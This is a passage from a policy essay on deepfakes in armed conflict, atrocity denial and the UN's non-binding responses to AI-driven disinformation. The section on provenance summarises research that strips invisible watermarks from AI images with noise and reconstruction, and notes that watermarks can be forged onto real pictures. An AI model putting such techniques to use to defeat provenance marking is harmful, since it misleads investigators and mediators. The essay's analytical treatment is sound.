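Doubt about genuine recordings may by now be a bigger problem than belief in fake ones. On 28 February 2026 US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some accounts run by Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts how investigators then confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani, who works for the human rights group WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute for its *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that the accusers had relied on impressions, such as the lighting being "too good".

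In Minab, the people who dismissed the evidence had not bombed anyone, unlike the guilty party in the usual account of the liar's dividend. They distrusted the Iranian government because it had often lied, and AI gave them a ready explanation for an image they did not want to accept. Chatbots can add to this confusion. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about his whereabouts.

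So far, the documented harm is mainly delay. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not changed his team's investigations but had slowed them down. Delay could matter more to a ceasefire monitor, who may have to establish within hours who fired first, than to a war-crimes investigator. It can also harm civilians. Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians in June 2025 struggling to tell whether warnings of Israeli strikes were real, while AI-generated alerts circulated alongside official ones.

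The closest link between a suspected deepfake and political violence comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had disappeared from public view after a stroke, and when he gave a stiff New Year's address on video, a political opponent called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader cited the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could govern. Analysts later found no sign of manipulation, but months of official secrecy about the president's health had made people suspicious. The soldiers could also have concluded that he was unfit even if they believed the video was real.

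*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when people had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so the exception for video may no longer hold.

### Less time to check

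Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in September 2025 that AI lowers the threshold for using force and shortens the time for decisions, leaving less room for diplomacy. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, he was talking about weapons, after a conflict in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He did not mention deepfakes, but his argument applies to them too, because a deepfake can cause harm if someone acts on it before it is exposed.

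Asif had once acted on a fake himself. In December 2016, as Pakistan's defence minister, he read a false article in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the threat was fictitious, and the matter ended. The hoax was plain text, and Asif responded with a public warning even though no deadline forced him to answer.

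A commander who fears a missile attack would check radar and satellite data, which a deepfake cannot alter, before social media. A deepfake alone is therefore unlikely to start a nuclear exchange. The danger is greater when a deepfake coincides with a real but ambiguous event, such as an unexplained explosion or a missile test that goes off course. An official who already suspects an attack may then take a fake recording of the enemy ordering it as confirmation.

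## What does Guterres want done, and who objects?

Guterres has addressed most of his requests to technology companies and governments, and fewer to the Security Council. He wants platforms to be open about how they work, AI developers to build in safeguards, and everyone involved to trace deception quickly when it threatens peace talks or elections. No treaty requires any of this. The United States objects to international control of AI, Russia doubts that the Council should discuss AI in general, and free-expression advocates worry about what governments will do in the name of fighting disinformation.

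### Three documents, none of them binding

In June 2023, a month before his first speech to the Council on AI, Guterres published a policy brief called *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms*. He named disinformation, misinformation and hate speech as the threats to information integrity, a much wider agenda than his 2019 strategy on hate speech. Deepfakes were a minor concern in the brief, which proposed a code of conduct under which platforms would stop putting engagement ahead of privacy and safety, and governments would protect a free press and avoid internet shutdowns.

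After a year of consultation, the code became the *Global Principles for Information Integrity*, a set of five principles that Guterres launched on 24 June 2024.

| Principle | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Societal trust and resilience | Governments, companies and media should not spread or amplify disinformation. Platforms should apply their safety rules consistently in every country and language, and prepare for crises and elections. |
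| Healthy incentives | Platforms should look for business models that do not put engagement ahead of human rights. Advertisers should check that their money does not fund disinformation. |
| Public empowerment | Platforms should give users more control over what they see and over their data. States should teach people to judge what they read and watch. |
| Independent, free and pluralistic media | States should protect journalists and keep the press free. News organisations should report accurately and ethically. |
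| Transparency and research | Platforms and AI developers should give researchers access to data and commission independent audits. States should release public information promptly. |

Most of these remedies would work slowly. Auditing a recommendation algorithm might reduce the audience for fakes over several years, which would ease polarisation, but it would not help a foreign minister who has an hour to decide whether a recording is genuine.

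The third document, the Global Digital Compact, has more political weight because governments negotiated it. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Governments promised that by 2030 they would teach digital literacy, strengthen independent media and get reliable information to people in crises. They also called on technology companies to identify AI-generated material through labels, watermarks and certificates of authenticity. According to Security Council Report, negotiators removed a separate action on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, from an earlier draft of the Pact.

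The brief and the Principles are recommendations from the Secretary-General, and the compact is a political commitment that no court can enforce, so companies can ignore all three. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users, and the UN documents gave no one the power to stop it. By contrast, China has legally required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty.

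By late 2026 the clearest results of the compact were two new bodies that deal with AI in general. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and report every year. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which alternates between Geneva and New York. Neither body can order a company to label a video. The most visible follow-up on information integrity has been an initiative that Brazil, UNESCO and the UN launched in November 2024 against false claims about climate change. The General Assembly plans to review the whole compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

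### What he asked for in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Guterres urged governments, platforms, media and civil society to work together to detect and deter AI-generated deception in conflicts, particularly deception aimed at peace processes, humanitarian access and elections. A forged recording of an aid worker discussing weapons deliveries, for instance, could persuade an armed group to close a road to food convoys. He also asked for openness about AI systems at every stage from design to use, for fast and verified attribution, and for safeguards that stop AI systems from spreading disinformation.

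In November 2026, Xinhua reports, Guterres called for people to engage in person "to defuse tensions and rebuild trust", and for companies to detect disinformation campaigns that incite violence. According to Arcia, he also said that technology can support mediation but cannot replace the human relationships on which peace depends. This is sensible, given that the African president who believed the French coup video learned it was false by asking Macron.

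An existing directory of contacts for cyber incidents could make such checks easier. States agreed in the General Assembly to set it up, and 121 of them had named a contact by January 2026, according to Security Council Report. A government could use it to ask whether a recording is genuine, but its designers had hacking in mind, and a cybersecurity official may not know what a president said on the phone.

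Guterres also wants companies to be accountable for what they build, as aircraft and medicine makers are. Xinhua reports that he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On the morning of that speech, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) had already given his deadline for governments. The comparison with aviation works better for AI that malfunctions than for deepfakes, because something has usually gone wrong when an aircraft crashes, while a voice-cloning tool that imitates a general is doing what its maker designed it to do.

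### Marking recordings

There are two main ways to mark where a recording came from. The first attaches a signed history to the file. The best-known standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others began developing in 2021. A camera or an editing program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the device and the edits made. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If both match, the file has not changed since signing.

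This record does not show whether the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a user showed that one of its cameras would put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. A more ordinary problem is that the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform removes it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying these credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave any indication that the video was not real, in a description viewers had to click to see.

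The second method is a watermark, a faint pattern that an AI system adds to the pixels or sound as it generates them. People don't notice it, but a matching detector does, and it can survive some cropping and compression. Watermarks work only if the developer adds them, and someone running a downloadable model on their own computer can usually switch them off. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also removed watermarks from finished images by adding noise and having another AI model reconstruct the pictures. For one watermark that had resisted earlier attacks, this removed 93 to 99 per cent of the marks and left the pictures looking much the same. Other researchers have copied watermarks onto genuine pictures, which a guilty party could do to pass off real evidence as fake.

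Both methods are most useful to people who want others to believe them. If a defence ministry signs every video it publishes, journalists have good reason to doubt an unsigned one. But the fakes most likely to cause a diplomatic crisis will probably look like leaks, such as an intercepted call or a voice message from a commander, and a genuine leak would have no signature either. Because most phones and cameras still sign nothing, a mediator can also infer very little from a missing signature.

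Marking can also put witnesses at risk. Someone who films soldiers shooting civilians may need to prove that the footage is real without revealing who or where they are. C2PA lets people leave out their identity, but anyone who relies on the standard has to make sure it is left out every time.

### Finding out who is responsible

"Attribution" can mean tracing a recording to its source or working out who ordered the deception. Investigators begin with technical traces, such as when accounts were registered, which servers they used and whether they posted the same material within seconds of each other. Companies can use the same traces to detect campaigns without judging each clip, and the method works on text as well as video. It does not work on encrypted private messages, such as those the Rubio impostor sent.

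The next steps are harder. Security Council Report explains that cyberattackers hide behind proxy servers and plant false clues. Forgers can use the same techniques. The organization adds that evidence is often spread across several countries, and that linking an operation to a device may not reveal who ordered it. To hold a government responsible, investigators must also show that it controlled, funded or supported the operation, or at least knew of it and tolerated it.

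Guterres asked for attribution that is both fast and verified, but these aims conflict. Albania's inquiry into the 2022 cyberattack took weeks, and a hasty accusation could cause the crisis that investigators are trying to prevent. To avoid overreacting, a government mainly needs to know whether a recording is genuine, and it can find out who made it later. The human rights group WITNESS already runs a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts to help them check whether recordings are genuine. A similar service for UN mediators would be cheap and would not require agreement about who was to blame.

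### The American objection

In September 2025 the US representative told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations summary. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members of the new scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

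Other governments see more danger in leaving AI to a few countries and companies. Musa Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, said in the same debate that Africa had suffered after "every critical invention", citing slavery and gunpowder. He called for a global framework to limit such harm. China's representative asked for consensus on global governance, and Panama's wanted an international regulatory framework.

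The American argument is weak as a criticism of the information-integrity agenda, because a voluntary label or a panel that writes reports gives the UN no control over anything. It is stronger against the framework with independent oversight that Guterres proposed in 2026. The objection matters either way, because many of the leading AI developers and the largest social platforms are American, and without Washington's support the UN can do little more than ask them to cooperate.

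### The Russian objection

Russia objects to general discussions of AI in the Security Council and wants them held where more states are represented. In September 2025, its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. According to Security Council Report, Russia also worries that the Council will pre-empt the results of specialised talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The United Nations summary of the December 2024 AI meeting records that Russia also warned against imposing Western-led rules.

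Supporters of a larger role reply that the Council is responsible for threats to peace whatever their source. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although a virus is further from its traditional work than a forged recording is. Russia and the other members agreed in October 2024 that the Council should take account of scientific advances that affect peace.

Russia still has a good point, whatever its motives. A council of fifteen states, five of them with vetoes, is poorly suited to writing AI rules for all 193 UN members. Brazil argued more moderately in 2023 that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but that states should not treat the whole subject as a security matter. Security Council Report offers small arms as a possible model. The General Assembly led the work on general standards, while the Council applied embargoes and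 sanctions in particular wars. For deepfakes, the Council would leave labelling standards to others and act when a forgery incites violence in a conflict already on its agenda.

Even that would be difficult if a permanent member were involved. Russia could veto any resolution about the forged Macron–Burnham transcript, for example.

### The free-expression objection

Free-expression advocates fear that governments will use rules against disinformation to silence critics. Irene Khan, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned in a 2021 report that vague laws against false information give officials wide discretion to punish journalists and opponents. Some governments have since passed such laws. In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and that October Turkey introduced prison terms of up to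 three years for publicly spreading false information. In both countries, officials and courts that critics do not trust decide what is false.

Guterres answers that free speech is part of information integrity. In his Principles, he asks states to protect journalists, and in the compact governments promised not to shut down the internet. Most of his requests to platforms concern openness and incentives, not the deletion of particular claims. This is a good answer on paper, but governments can ignore the safeguards as easily as the rest of what he asks for, and still quote the UN's warnings about disinformation when they pass a new law.

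Security Council Report explains that some states prefer the term "information security", which covers harmful content as well as attacks on computers, and link it to a state's right to regulate its own information space. A government with that view can endorse "information integrity" and mean something quite different by it than a press-freedom group does. Deepfakes add a further danger, because a government with the legal power to declare recordings false could exploit the liar's dividend, dismissing genuine footage of its own police as fake and jailing people who share it.

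This is the most serious of the three objections because the harm is already happening. It applies much less to provenance marking or a mediator's hotline than to laws that punish falsehood, so the UN should say plainly that it opposes such laws.

### What the Council has done

The Council held 23 thematic meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal, according to Security Council Report. Its list includes five on AI. Only one, the Arria-formula meeting of December 2023, had disinformation in its title. The meetings have continued in 2026, with an open debate in October on threats to shipping from drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks, Global Issues reports.

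Agreed texts are much rarer. By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. In it the Council promises to "take into account scientific advances more systematically", but only "where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". Earlier drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists, but negotiators removed all of this. They also removed a reference to the need to anticipate scientific developments, although Switzerland had called the meeting "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". Disinformation was not the main concern there. One speaker's examples were quantum technology and artificial general intelligence,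 according to the meeting record, the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024).

None of the Council texts that Security Council Report collected up to March 2026 mentions deepfakes, though the list is preliminary and a passing mention elsewhere is possible. The closest wording is "false and falsified information", which appears in some of the 2025 mandates. In September 2026 the Council agreed a presidential statement on terrorism, its first in five years, after reportedly tense talks over the language on new technology, according to Global Issues. The summary in Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) covers terrorists' use of the internet and drones but does not mention deepfakes.

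The informal expert group that first met on 18 November 2026 may prove more useful than another statement. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March, because interested members could start one without a resolution or everyone's consent. Britain started one this way in 2009 on protecting civilians, and it hears from UN agencies before the Council renews a mission's mandate. If the new group works in the same way, its members could ask whether forged recordings are endangering peacekeepers or a ceasefire in a particular country, and suggest wording for the mandate. But participation in such groups is voluntary, and their discussions are not binding.

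The Secretary-General also has an option that requires no new body. His officials can ask to brief the Council privately under "any other business", as the heads of peace operations and operational support did in October 2023 about the UN's withdrawal from Mali. Security Council Report suggests using these briefings to discuss disinformation campaigns against UN personnel. A fake that threatened a ceasefire would be another good reason to ask for one, and members would have less reason to posture without a public record.
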